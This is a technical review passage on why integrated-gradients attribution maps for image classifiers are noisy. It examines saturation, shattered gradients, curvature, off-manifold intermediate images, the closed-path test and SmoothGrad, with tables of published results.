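*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* makes the opposite assumption, that noise along the path averages to zero and is uncorrelated from one point to the next. Its experiment adds independent random noise with variance 1 to the gradients of three simple three-variable functions and repeats this 1,000 times. The attributions from integrated gradients had a variance of about 0.01, as the formula predicts for r = 0 and 100 steps. Because the added noise is uncorrelated by design, the experiment confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about trained networks. If their gradient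 noise is correlated, this model underestimates how much of it remains in the attributions.

### Saturated segments

The most direct evidence about where attributions accumulate comes from Miglani and colleagues. In 2020 they cut each path at the point where the logit had completed a chosen percentage of its rise, then computed integrated gradients separately for the two pieces. With a cut at 90%, completeness guarantees that the attributions before it sum to 90% of the change in the logit, and those after it to 10%. To compare the sizes of the individual attributions, they took the norm of each map. The results below are averages over 2,500 ImageNet photographs, with a grey baseline:

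| Network | Position of 90% cut | Norm after ÷ norm before | Position of 99% cut | Norm after ÷ norm before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.49 | 1.57 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.61 | 1.05 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

On all three networks, the last tenth of the rise produced larger attributions than the first nine tenths. On ResNet-50, the last hundredth alone produced attributions as large as everything before it. The complete map was therefore more similar to the map from the saturated segment (cosine similarity 0.85 to 0.88) than to the map from the earlier segment (0.63 to 0.80). The similarity between the two segments' maps was only 0.26 to 0.47. *IG2* (2024) calls this accumulation of noisy attributions where the output barely changes "saturation effects".

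Miglani and colleagues attribute the result to the length of the saturated segment. The gradient peaks where the logit rises and is smaller afterwards, but it stays well above zero and is summed over many more points. This explanation fits Inception-v3, where the saturated segment covers 72% of the path. It is less convincing for VGG-19, where the 90% cut falls almost exactly in the middle on average, yet the second half still produced attributions 1.7 times as large. Either the gradients there were not much smaller, or they pointed in more consistent directions and so cancelled less. The second possibility would agree with the correlation Kapishnikov and colleagues reported. But a few photographs with a very early cut can inflate an average of ratios, so this is only a hint.

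To test whether the large attributions were misleading, Miglani and colleagues set pixels to the baseline value in order of attribution, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and measured the area between the two output curves. A ranking with no information would score about zero. The maps from the saturated segment scored 0.157 on Inception-v3, 0.088 on ResNet-50 and 0.081 on VGG-19, compared with 0.284, 0.171 and 0.142 for the earlier segment. The saturated maps were also less stable under small random changes to the photograph. By this test, the gradients in the saturated segment are about half as informative as the earlier ones, but they are not pure noise.

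In 2026, Myana and colleagues found a third segment. They moved from a black image to each of 100 ImageNet photographs in 200 steps and averaged the network's output across the photographs at each step. The output was flat at first, then changed rapidly, then reached a plateau. The 2020 study's two-part split groups the flat first segment with the rise, so it counts any noise from the dimmest images as part of the supposedly informative segment.

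Myana and colleagues describe gradient spikes in both flat segments as noisier than those in between. However, they plot the Gini coefficient of the weights that each method gives to the pixels at each step, which is 0 when all pixels have equal weight and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all the weight. This coefficient measures concentration, and they note in their appendix that a map concentrated on the object can have similar statistics to one concentrated on a handful of noise pixels. The measurement shows where the output changes, but not how much noise each segment contributes.

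There is also a case for trusting the end of the path more than the beginning, because the final intermediate images are almost identical to the photograph, so the gradients there describe how the network treats the input being explained. Akhtar and Jalwana make a similar argument with a piecewise linear function. In a simplified version of their example, the gradient is (1, 4) until both features reach 1, and (4, 1) after that. From a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions at (1.5, 1.5) are 3 and 4.5. The second feature ranks higher, although the function depends four times as strongly on the first at that input. At (4, 4), the attributions are 13 and 7, so the ranking reverses even though the gradient at the input is still (4, 1).

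The output in this example doesn't saturate. It rises at the same rate along the whole path, because the along-path part of the gradient is (2.5, 2.5) on both pieces. Only the across-path part changes, from (−1.5, 1.5) to (1.5, −1.5). Its early values help explain how the score arose between the baseline and the input, but they mislead someone who wants to know which feature matters at the input, so whether they are noise depends on the question. Akhtar and Jalwana want to know which features matter at the input, so they recommend a baseline on the same linear piece as the input.

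### Shattered gradients

A different explanation is that depth makes gradients noisy. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) plotted the gradients of untrained ReLU networks at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Each network took one number as input and had 200 units in each layer. With a single hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it was almost indistinguishable from white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

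They prove that in a plain network, the correlation between a unit's gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers between that unit and the output. "Typical" means that each input activates half of the units in every layer and that a quarter of the units are active for both, so a unit that is active for the first input has an even chance of being active for the second. The gradient is a sum over routes through the network, and a route contributes only if all its units are active. The chance that a route active for the first input is also active for the second therefore halves with every layer.

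Many modern networks include skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. Balduzzi and colleagues show that when these are combined with batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of each layer's values), the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. For a 100-layer network of this kind, their model predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's contribution is scaled down to a tenth.

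Several later papers, including those by Myana and colleagues and by Akhtar and Jalwana, list shattered gradients as a source of noise in path-based attributions. Akhtar and Jalwana add that averaging over several baselines is known to deal with the problem well. But Balduzzi and colleagues analyzed untrained networks and expect shattering to decrease during training, so we cannot infer from their analysis how rough a trained classifier's gradients are.

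Shattering would also produce a different kind of noise from the one observed. If gradients at different points were nearly uncorrelated, r would be close to zero and a few hundred steps would average most of the noise away. Shattering could help explain why a gradient map from a single image looks so rough, or why some networks need many steps. It doesn't easily explain noise that persists after 200 steps, and it conflicts with the correlation seen on the house finch path.

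The two findings may concern different pairs of images. The theorem compares inputs that activate largely different units, whereas the images on a path from black are copies of one photograph at different brightness. If a ReLU network has no bias terms (constants added before each ReLU) and black is the zero input, dimming the photograph scales every value inside the network by the same factor and switches no unit on or off. The gradient is then identical along the whole path, however deep the network is. Most real networks have bias terms, so their gradients change along the path, but dimmed copies of a photograph probably still share more active units than two unrelated inputs do.

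### Curvature of the output surface

The third proposed cause is the shape of the surfaces on which the output is constant. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to the surface through that point. If the surface bends sharply, the gradient can point in a very different direction a short distance along it, even though the output is the same.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turned this into a bound. Let n(p) be the gradient at p, scaled to length 1. For two points p and q on the same surface, under mild conditions on the network,

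‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · D(p, q)

where λ is the largest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood and D is the distance from p to q measured along the surface. The theorem covers networks with softplus units, which are smooth versions of ReLUs. ReLUs themselves produce sharp kinks, where the curvature has no limit.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested six attribution methods, including integrated gradients. For each method, they took 100 photographs and altered each one almost imperceptibly until its attribution map resembled that of an unrelated photograph. On VGG-16, an image classifier, no predicted class changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. Averaging gradients along a path did not protect integrated gradients from this manipulation. Computing the maps from a smoothed version of the network recovered the originals, which supports curvature as the cause.

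These results concern neighbouring inputs, and applying them to noise along a path requires a further argument. In a saturated segment, the output is nearly constant, so the path runs almost within one of these surfaces. The bound then limits how quickly the gradient can turn along the path. If curvature is low, the gradient keeps roughly the same direction and its component perpendicular to the path adds up from step to step, whereas high curvature lets the gradient turn often, so contributions from different steps may cancel. Curvature is therefore a better explanation for why similar photographs can have very different maps than for why noise accumulates within one map.

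*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates how the gradient changes drastically along a line through a region of high curvature, but gradually where curvature is low. Networks trained to have low curvature gave nearly constant explanations, which is good evidence that high curvature causes unstable maps. Kapishnikov and colleagues say that their observations agree with this account, although they plotted the size and similarity of gradients, not the curvature.

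### The closed-path test

None of these measurements can be compared with a correct attribution map. Kapishnikov and colleagues tried to construct a case with a known answer. Their path started at a photograph A, went to a random point B, then to a second random point C, and back to A. They applied the attribution method to each segment and added the results. They argue that each feature's total attribution should be zero because the path ends where it began, and that any other value is error.

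They ran this on 50 random paths for each of 200 ImageNet photographs, 10,000 paths in all. They compared integrated gradients with their own method, Guided IG, which bends the path to avoid large gradients. The table gives the squared error per feature, averaged over images, pixels and colour channels:

| Network | Integrated gradients | Guided IG | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2 |
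| Inception | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 |
| ResNet | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 |

The difference is large and consistent, but its meaning depends on the assumption that each feature's correct attribution around a closed path is zero. Completeness requires only that the attributions sum to zero across features. To get zero for each feature separately, Kapishnikov and colleagues define the true attribution as the average over all possible paths from A to A. Reversing a path flips the sign of each attribution, so the average is zero if it gives each path and its reverse equal weight. But this definition is a choice, and it does not imply that any single closed path should give zero.

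The function F(x, y) = xy is a noise-free counterexample. Take A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (1, 1). The attributions for x and y are 0 and 0 from A to B, 0 and 1 from B to C, and −0.5 and −0.5 on the straight line back to A. The totals are −0.5 for x and 0.5 for y. The function is smooth and the integrals are exact, so the test has detected the interaction between the two features. Without interactions, the attributions don't depend on the path, so the totals are zero however erratic the gradients are.

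Passing the test is not proof of quality either. Suppose a method ignored the gradients and gave every pixel an equal share of the change in output. Its attributions would satisfy completeness on each segment. Around any closed path they would add up to zero for every pixel, because the total change in output is zero. It would get a perfect score with a completely uniform map. (It would, of course, violate the requirement that unused features get nothing.)

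Another difficulty is that if B and C consist of random pixel values, the three segments pass through images very different from the dimmed photographs on an ordinary path, and the network may behave differently on those images.

A lower error could also reflect smaller attributions. Halving all of a method's attributions would cut its squared error to a quarter without improving the relative accuracy of the map. This is plausible for Guided IG, which is motivated by the aim of minimising the total absolute contribution of all features along the path. Kapishnikov and colleagues compare raw squared errors without dividing by the size of the maps. The square roots of the ratios in the table range from 1.9 to 2.3, so size alone would account for Guided IG's whole advantage if its attributions were smaller by that factor.

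Stability results from Myana and colleagues suggest that size matters. They made 50 small random changes to each of 100 photographs and recorded the largest change in the map. In absolute terms, Guided IG was more stable than integrated gradients on all six networks, by factors of 1.5 to 4.1. They also computed a relative measure, which divides the change in the map by the map's size and the change in the photograph by the photograph's size. Lower values mean greater stability:

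| Network | Absolute: integrated gradients | Absolute: Guided IG | Relative: integrated gradients | Relative: Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 30.3 | 88.4 |
| EfficientNet | 0.35 | 0.23 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 23.1 | 30.2 |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 0.22 | 20.6 | 20.3 |
| EVA-02 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 134.2 | 21.6 |
| DeiT3 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 42.1 | 49.9 |

On the relative measure, Guided IG was less stable on four networks, about equally stable on ViT-Base and much more stable only on EVA-02. This is a different test on different networks, so it can't be used to determine how much of the closed-path result comes from the size of the attributions. Dividing each closed-path error by the size of the attributions on its three segments would measure this directly.

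## Testing whether intermediate images have left the training distribution

Correlated gradients, saturated segments and curvature describe how a network's output behaves along the path, but they don't explain why a network that classifies photographs well would have misleading gradients there. A common explanation is that the intermediate images are unlike anything in the training data. *Denoising Diffusion Path* (2024), which introduces a new kind of path, states that intermediate images often diverge from the training distribution and that this makes the noise worse.

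### The claim in four steps

The explanation is a chain of four claims, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others:

1. Intermediate images differ from the images in the training set. Researchers usually assume this from how the images look.
2. Training therefore did not constrain the network's behaviour on them. This is an inference, and it can only be true to a degree, because networks generalise beyond their training images.
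3. The network's gradients on them are therefore arbitrary. Experiments have found gradients that point mostly away from the data, but at realistic images rather than intermediate ones.
4. The sum along the path includes those gradients, so the attribution map does too. This follows from the formula.

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, used functions of two features to show how gradients far from an input affect its attributions. They placed a bump in the output, moved it around a circle centred on the origin, and recorded the attributions at the fixed point (1, 1). The bump stayed far from that point, yet the integrated gradients attributions changed substantially when it crossed the straight line from the baseline to (1, 1). If the bump's centre lies slightly to one side of the line, the gradient tilts towards the centre throughout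 the crossing, which moves credit from one feature to the other. But Murphy and Shrestha designed the functions by hand, so the test doesn't show whether training produces such bumps in real networks.

Kim, Lee and colleagues explain the noise differently. A straight-line path fades in a photograph's fine detail at the same rate as its broad shapes, and they argue that fine detail early in the path triggers erratic gradients. If they are right, a path of blurred images could produce a clean attribution map even though blurred images are not typical photographs.

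### Two constructed examples

Suppose a model computes F = u + v from two features, u and v, that are always 0 or 1, such as the answers to two yes-or-no questions. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each feature an attribution of 1.

Now add the term 6u(1 − u)v to the model. This term is zero whenever u is 0 or 1, so the output is unchanged for every possible input, and no test on real inputs could tell the two models apart. On the straight line, however, u = v = α, and the term contributes

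for u: ∫₀¹ 6(1 − 2α)α dα = −1

for v: ∫₀¹ 6α(1 − α) dα = +1

The attributions become 0 and 2, so u seems irrelevant. The whole change comes from inputs such as (0.5, 0.5), which can never occur. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to models that agree on all inputs, including impossible ones. The Shapley–Shubik rule, which switches features one at a time, evaluates only possible inputs here and gives both models attributions of 1 and 1.

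Even if the path passes only through realistic inputs, the attributions can depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic ones. Suppose a dataset has features x, u and v, where u and v are always equal, like readings from two sensors in the same place. The models F = x and G = x + 10(u − v) then agree on all the data. With baseline (0, 0, 0) and input (1, 1, 1), every point on the straight path has u = v, so the path never leaves the data. Yet integrated gradients gives attributions of 1, 0 and 0 for F, and 1, +10 and −10 for G.

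The difference arises because the gradient of G, (1, 10, −10), has a component (0, 10, −10) that points towards inputs where u and v differ, and the data contain no such inputs. Projecting the gradient onto the plane u = v removes that component and leaves (1, 0, 0), the same as for F. Projection would not fix the example with binary features, because the possible inputs there are isolated points, with no realistic directions to project onto. A method that ignores everything outside the data needs both realistic intermediate inputs and projected gradients.

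Projection can also give credit to features the model does not use, which violates the requirement that such features get zero attribution. For the model F = u, again with u and v always equal, the gradient with respect to u and v is (1, 0). Projecting it gives (½, ½), so v gets half the credit even though the model does not depend on it.

### Tangent and normal gradients

For photographs, the plane u = v becomes a curved data manifold. At each image on it, the tangent directions are the small changes that keep the image realistic, such as turning an object slightly, and the normal directions are perpendicular to all of these. Adding independent noise to every pixel moves an image almost entirely in normal directions. Any gradient is the sum of a tangent part and a normal part.

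Splitting the gradient into parts tangent and normal to the data manifold differs from splitting it into parts along and across the path. If the path stays on the manifold, its direction is one of many tangent directions, so the across-path part contains the rest of the tangent part as well as the whole normal part. Discarding only the normal part might therefore keep information that discarding the whole across-path part would remove, and completeness would still hold.

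A classifier's outputs on the manifold determine how its output changes in tangent directions but not in normal ones. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) used this in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* to prove that, for any classifier and any target map, a second classifier exists with the same output everywhere on the manifold and a gradient that closely matches the target. With the values suitably scaled, the mean squared error between the gradient and the target is at most k/n, where k is the dimension of the manifold and n is the number of input values. This is because only k of the n gradient components have to match the original classifier's, and the rest can match the target. If k is 10 and n is 1,024, the error is at most about 0.01. The theorem also covers gradient times input and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation, but not integrated gradients.

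In one example, a bank scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, so anyone who sees the gradient can tell that the bank discriminates. The bank then adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Because 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, so the two financial features now appear to matter most. Projecting either gradient onto the plane of possible applicants gives about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax, which makes gender the largest again.

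Anders and colleagues also manipulated image classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). They trained a second network to reproduce the original's outputs while making its attribution maps show the number 42. A single manipulated network produced this image with the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The structural similarity between its maps and the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Its output probabilities differed from the original's by a mean squared error of about 0.001, and its accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

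Projecting the maps largely undid the manipulation. For the digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues estimated the tangent directions from the nearest training images. CIFAR10 did not have enough similar images for this, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. The tangent directions are those in which the rebuilt image changes most when the numbers change. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked alike and were less noisy than the unprojected maps. Anders and colleagues attribute the noise to normal components, which training leaves essentially random.

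The experiment shows that a network can perform well on the data and still have almost any attribution map. However, the second network was explicitly trained to produce misleading maps, so the experiment does not establish that ordinary training produces them.

### How far ordinary gradients follow the data

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the tangent part in networks that nobody had manipulated. To know the manifold exactly, they trained a generative autoencoder on handwritten digits and used it to produce a new dataset, in which 10 numbers determine all 1,024 pixels of each image. For each attribution map, they divided the length of the tangent part by the length of the whole. The result is 1 for a map that lies entirely in tangent directions and 0 for one that lies entirely in normal directions. Even a random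 vector scores about √(k/n), which is 0.1 here. The averages were:

| Attribution on generated digits | Tangent fraction |
|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 |
| Gradient, ordinary network | 0.31 |
| Input times gradient, ordinary network | 0.40 |
| Gradient, adversarially trained network | 0.68 |

Adversarial training means training on images with small alterations designed to cause errors. The ordinary gradient aligns with the data manifold much better than chance, but it is still mostly perpendicular to it. If the tangent part has 0.31 of the gradient's total length, the perpendicular part has √(1 − 0.31²) = 0.95 of it.

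During training, the fraction started at chance level, rose quickly, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. The fall means that either the normal part grew or the tangent part shrank, so the large normal part is not just a remnant of the random starting weights. Bordt and colleagues prove that even a classifier with no test errors can have gradients that are entirely tangent for nearly half of the images and entirely normal for nearly half.

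Integrated gradients had a higher tangent fraction than the plain gradient on all six datasets, which seems to contradict the distribution-shift claim. But on the generated digits and CIFAR10, the improvement probably came from multiplying the gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, while averaging along the path reduced the alignment. Input times gradient does the same multiplication with a zero baseline but uses only the gradient at the image itself, and it had the highest fraction of the four methods on both datasets. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the image, had the highest fraction on three other datasets, which contained handwritten characters, chest X-rays and retinal photographs.

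When participants compared two maps of the same digit, they also chose the one with the larger fraction in the tangent space as more structured in 315 of 600 comparisons, and the other in 143. But a map can look structured without describing the network, as a random vector from the tangent space does. Bordt and colleagues therefore treat alignment with the data as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. The same caution applies to the cleaner maps that Anders and colleagues obtained by projection.

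A later method estimates something close to the projected gradient without computing a gradient at all. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to make K slightly different versions of an image. They record the network's output for each version and compute

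(1/K) · Σₖ (x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x̄)(f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − f̄)

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is a version, f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) is its output, and x̄ and f̄ are the averages. For small variations, this is approximately the gradient multiplied by the covariance matrix of the versions. If all the versions lie on a flat piece of the manifold, the matrix removes the normal part of the gradient. In the example with two sensors, every version would have u = v, so the attributions of +10 and −10 would disappear. The matrix also stretches the tangent directions in which the versions vary most, so the result isn't exactly the projected gradient. The theory assumes that the manifold is locally flat and that the versions actually lie on it.

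### The drift argument

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* that Guided IG's path leaves the data manifold even if it starts there. At each step, Guided IG changes only a fraction of the pixels, typically the 10% with the smallest gradients. Realistic changes to a photograph usually alter many pixels in a coordinated way, so such a step will rarely be purely tangent to the manifold.

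Their proof relies on the reach of the manifold, written τ. This is the largest distance such that every point closer than τ to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. The reach of a circle, for example, is its radius. If two points on the manifold are a distance r apart, with r less than τ, the second point lies within r²/(2τ) of the tangent plane at the first. Now take a step Δ from a point on the manifold, and let Δ⊥ be its normal part. Suppose that

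‖Δ‖ ≤ τ/2  and  ‖Δ⊥‖ > ‖Δ‖²/τ

The new point is then too far from the tangent plane to be on the manifold.

For example, on a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.1 to the right from the point (0.707, 0.707) changes only the first coordinate. The part of this step normal to the circle is 0.071, well above the threshold of 0.1²/1 = 0.01, and the new point is 0.073 outside the circle.

The proposition applies only when the step starts on the manifold. Guided IG usually starts from a black image, so the proposition doesn't cover the first step unless a black image counts as realistic. Once a step has left the manifold, the proposition doesn't cover the next one either. It also assumes that the normal part is large enough, which Kim, Lim and colleagues justify by arguing that tangent directions rarely line up with individual pixels. That is plausible, but the conclusion is weak because it is only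 that the new image is not exactly on the manifold, which might also be true of a photograph with slightly different sensor noise.

To argue that the drift matters, the paper adds up the steps:

distance from the manifold after K steps ≤ Σ ‖Δ⊥‖ + terms due to curvature

It concludes that the accumulated deviation becomes significant. But the sum of the normal parts is only an upper bound on the drift, so a large sum doesn't show that the drift is large. Later steps can cancel earlier ones, and they must, because Guided IG ends exactly at the photograph. If the photograph itself counts as realistic, the distance from the manifold is zero there, even though the sum has reached its maximum.

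None of this applies directly to the straight-line path, which changes every pixel at once. How unusual its intermediate images are depends on the baseline. A black baseline gives images that look like underexposed photographs, so the path may hardly leave the manifold if the manifold includes photographs at every exposure. A grey baseline gives low-contrast images, while a random-noise baseline gives photographs covered in static, which are much less likely to appear in a training set.

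In 2021, Kapishnikov and colleagues argued that a path is less likely to cross regions far outside the training distribution if it stays close to the straight line. They therefore offered a version of Guided IG that returns to the straight line at fixed points. Kim, Lim and colleagues object that this brings back the noise Guided IG was meant to avoid.

They also tested their claim about drift on 100 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet18 network. They measured the distance from each intermediate image to the final photograph using LPIPS, which uses a network's internal activations to estimate how different two images look to people. The distance was higher for Guided IG than for their own method, which takes its intermediate images from an autoencoder.

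They describe LPIPS as a proxy for distance from the manifold, not a direct measure of it. A sharp photograph of a different animal would be far from the input by this measure but still realistic. The comparison also omits the straight-line path, so it provides no evidence about the images that integrated gradients uses.

### Ways to test a path

Several methods test more directly whether a particular path leaves the training distribution. One uses an out-of-distribution detector, which scores how unusual an image is compared with the training data, for example by measuring how far the internal activations it produces are from those of the nearest training images. Scoring a few thousand photographs that the network did not train on gives a normal range, and intermediate images count as unusual if their scores fall outside it. A detector may respond to brightness alone, so the reference photographs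 should include naturally dark ones.

Another option is to pass each intermediate image through an autoencoder trained on the same kind of data and measure the reconstruction error. The raw error is misleading on a path that starts from a black image, because a photograph dimmed to a tenth of its brightness has a tenth of the error when the relative error is the same. Dividing the error by the norm of the image's pixel values corrects for this. A low error is still weak evidence that an image is realistic, because some autoencoders also reconstruct unfamiliar images well.

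Checking the network's confidence along the path takes the least extra computation, since computing the gradients already produces the outputs. If the network has low confidence on images that a person recognises easily, those images may be outside the training distribution. Near a black baseline, however, low confidence is correct because little of the image is visible. High confidence doesn't show that an image is within the distribution, because networks can also be very confident about meaningless patterns.

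These tests show how unusual the images are, but not whether this causes the noise. To test that, researchers can continue training the network on faded copies of its training photographs, recompute the attribution maps, and see whether the noise falls. If it does, the lack of such images in the original training set is a likely cause.

If the noise doesn't fall, the test is inconclusive. In the example with two sensors, F and G already agree at every point on the path, so training G on those points need not change the gradients that produce +10 and −10. Changing them would require training on inputs beside the path, where u and v differ slightly. Adversarial training uses altered images of this kind, which may be why it raised the tangent fraction so much.

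### Separating distribution shift from saturation

Retraining a network on faded images also lengthens the saturated segment of the path, because the network learns to recognise very dim photographs and so reaches its final output earlier.

Training two networks on the same faded photographs with different target outputs could help separate the effects of saturation and distribution shift. One network would be trained to give full confidence at every brightness, and the other to give confidence in proportion to brightness. The intermediate images would be within both networks' training distribution, but only the first network would have a long saturated segment. If its maps were much noisier, saturation would be the more likely cause. Comparing the original network with a retrained one whose output rises in the same way along the path would test the effect of distribution shift.

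Existing results provide less direct evidence. Miglani and colleagues found that the saturated segment of the path, which is closer to the photograph, produced larger attributions than the rest. If unfamiliar images were the main source of noise, we might expect most of it to come from near the baseline instead, where the images are least like the photograph.

The comparison by Kim, Lim and colleagues includes two older methods whose paths run through the compressed representation of an autoencoder, which should keep the intermediate images more realistic. Enhanced IG takes a straight line through that representation, and Manifold IG approximates a shortest curve. The table gives their DiffID scores on ImageNet photographs, where higher is better:

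| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.136 | 0.247 | 0.202 |
| Enhanced IG | 0.133 | 0.244 | 0.194 |
| Manifold IG | 0.152 | 0.217 | 0.160 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.284 | 0.277 |

Across three datasets and three networks, the two autoencoder methods scored below ordinary integrated gradients in 17 of 18 comparisons. On ImageNet, Guided IG scored best of the four methods, even though it supposedly drifts off the manifold. More realistic images alone do not seem to have improved the scores.

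These results call for caution because an autoencoder can produce blurred or distorted images, so the paths may have been less realistic than intended. DiffID also feeds the network altered images, which may be unfamiliar to it too. And when Kim, Lim and colleagues applied the rule from Guided IG inside an autoencoder, their method scored higher than Guided IG in all nine combinations of dataset and network. Realistic images may therefore help when the path also avoids large gradients.

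Murphy and Shrestha's method, Reveal-IG, is further evidence that intermediate images do not have to be realistic. It adds independent random noise to every pixel and gradually reduces the noise as the image appears, leaving some at the end. These images look little like typical photographs, but Murphy and Shrestha report that the method came first or second on every measure they used for two ImageNet networks. They averaged over 10 noisy images at each of 50 steps, so arbitrary gradients at individual images may have cancelled out. If so, the quality of the explanation depends on whether errors at different images are correlated, as well as on whether the images resemble the training data. None of these comparisons varied the realism of the images while holding saturation fixed.

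### True to the model or true to the data

Integrated gradients explains a function, which includes the network's behaviour away from the data. One can therefore object to treating that behaviour as a source of error, as everything so far has done. The same disagreement arose over Shapley values, the general form of the Shapley–Shubik rule. Computing them requires the model's output when only some features are known, so the unknown features have to be filled in somehow.

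The interventional version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, which can create impossible combinations. The conditional version uses only values that are likely given the known features. If the model is F = u and the features u and v are always equal, the interventional version gives all the credit to u, while the conditional version gives half to each, as projecting the gradient did.

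Sarpong and Commey summarise the two positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management. They object that the interventional version evaluates the model where data never occur and can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features. The attributions of +10 and −10 in the sensor example are an extreme case of this.

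Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application, and they test this with two cases. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by attribution and replaced up to 10 of them with their average values, one at a time. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster because it credits only features the model uses.

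The other case used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes. The fitted model used only some of each group of correlated genes, and the conditional version spread the credit to the others. Chen and colleagues also tried a different kind of linear model, which itself spreads weight over correlated genes. A user who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the model instead of the explanation.

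*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) disagrees with part of this division and argues that conditional values are true to the model as well as to the data. It splits each conditional attribution into the feature's direct effect on the model and its indirect effect through related features. Reporting both parts would show a user how much of v's credit comes only from its correlation with u.

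Integrated gradients is closer to the interventional side, since it sets pixels to chosen values whether or not the resulting image could occur. For images, Bordt and colleagues instead hold that an attribution with no meaningful relationship to the data is not an explanation, even if the network is highly sensitive to it. But Kim, Chung and colleagues point out that following the raw gradient can change a network's prediction while the image looks the same to a person. Someone checking whether a classifier is secure against such alterations needs to see the normal part of the gradient.

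Which gradient to use for the bank's manipulated model depends on the question. An auditor checking for discrimination needs the projected gradient, which shows that gender dominates. If an engineer wants to know how a mistyped tax record affects the score, the unprojected gradient is the right one, because tax has a weight of −1,000 and an error of 0.1 changes the score by 100.

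## Reducing noise while keeping the straight-line path

Nobody has settled what causes the noise, but several methods try to reduce it by combining the gradients differently, without choosing a new path. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. IDGI and entropy-regularized integrated gradients (ERIG) use a different rule to divide each step's change in output among the features. Path-sampled integrated gradients gives more weight to the gradients near the end of the path.

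### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad can be added to any attribution method. With integrated gradients, it has three steps:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel of the image.
2. Compute integrated gradients along the straight line from the usual baseline to the noisy copy.
3. Repeat with fresh noise and average the maps.

Each map needs one gradient per path step for every noisy copy, so 50 copies with 200 steps each need 10,000 gradients. Myana and colleagues timed integrated gradients on a ResNet101 network at about 1.6 milliseconds per step. At that speed, the map would take 16 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single copy.

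Extra steps along one path do not remove errors that are correlated from step to step. Averaging over noisy copies of the photograph may remove more of them, because the copies' paths sample gradients beside the original path, where the errors may differ. At each intermediate image, the added noise is scaled by α, so the sampled paths are far apart near the photograph and almost identical near the baseline. SmoothGrad should therefore work best on gradient errors near the photograph.

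Averaging gradients over Gaussian noise also changes what the map explains. The result is the gradient of a smoothed network, whose output for an image is the original network's average output over noisy copies of that image. By completeness, the attributions sum to the average output for the noisy copies minus the output at the baseline. If the noise makes the network much less confident, the map explains a weaker prediction than the one the user asked about.

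In 2021, Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well maps with and without SmoothGrad agreed with regions that people had marked. They also scored a simple edge detector, which compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and ignores the network. The AUC values, with a black baseline, were:

| Images and network | Integrated gradients | With SmoothGrad | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.629 | 0.742 | 0.611 |
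| ImageNet, Inception | 0.655 | 0.773 | 0.610 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.669 | 0.781 | 0.611 |
| Open Images, ResNet | 0.557 | 0.662 | 0.606 |
| Retina, Inception | 0.833 | 0.637 | 0.643 |

SmoothGrad raised the score by more than 0.1 on all the ordinary photographs, but on the retinal images it lowered the score to about that of the edge detector. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that smoothing works poorly on these images because sparser maps may be preferable. The black surround may also contribute, because adding noise to its pixels lets them receive credit even with a black baseline. The retinal test used only 165 images.

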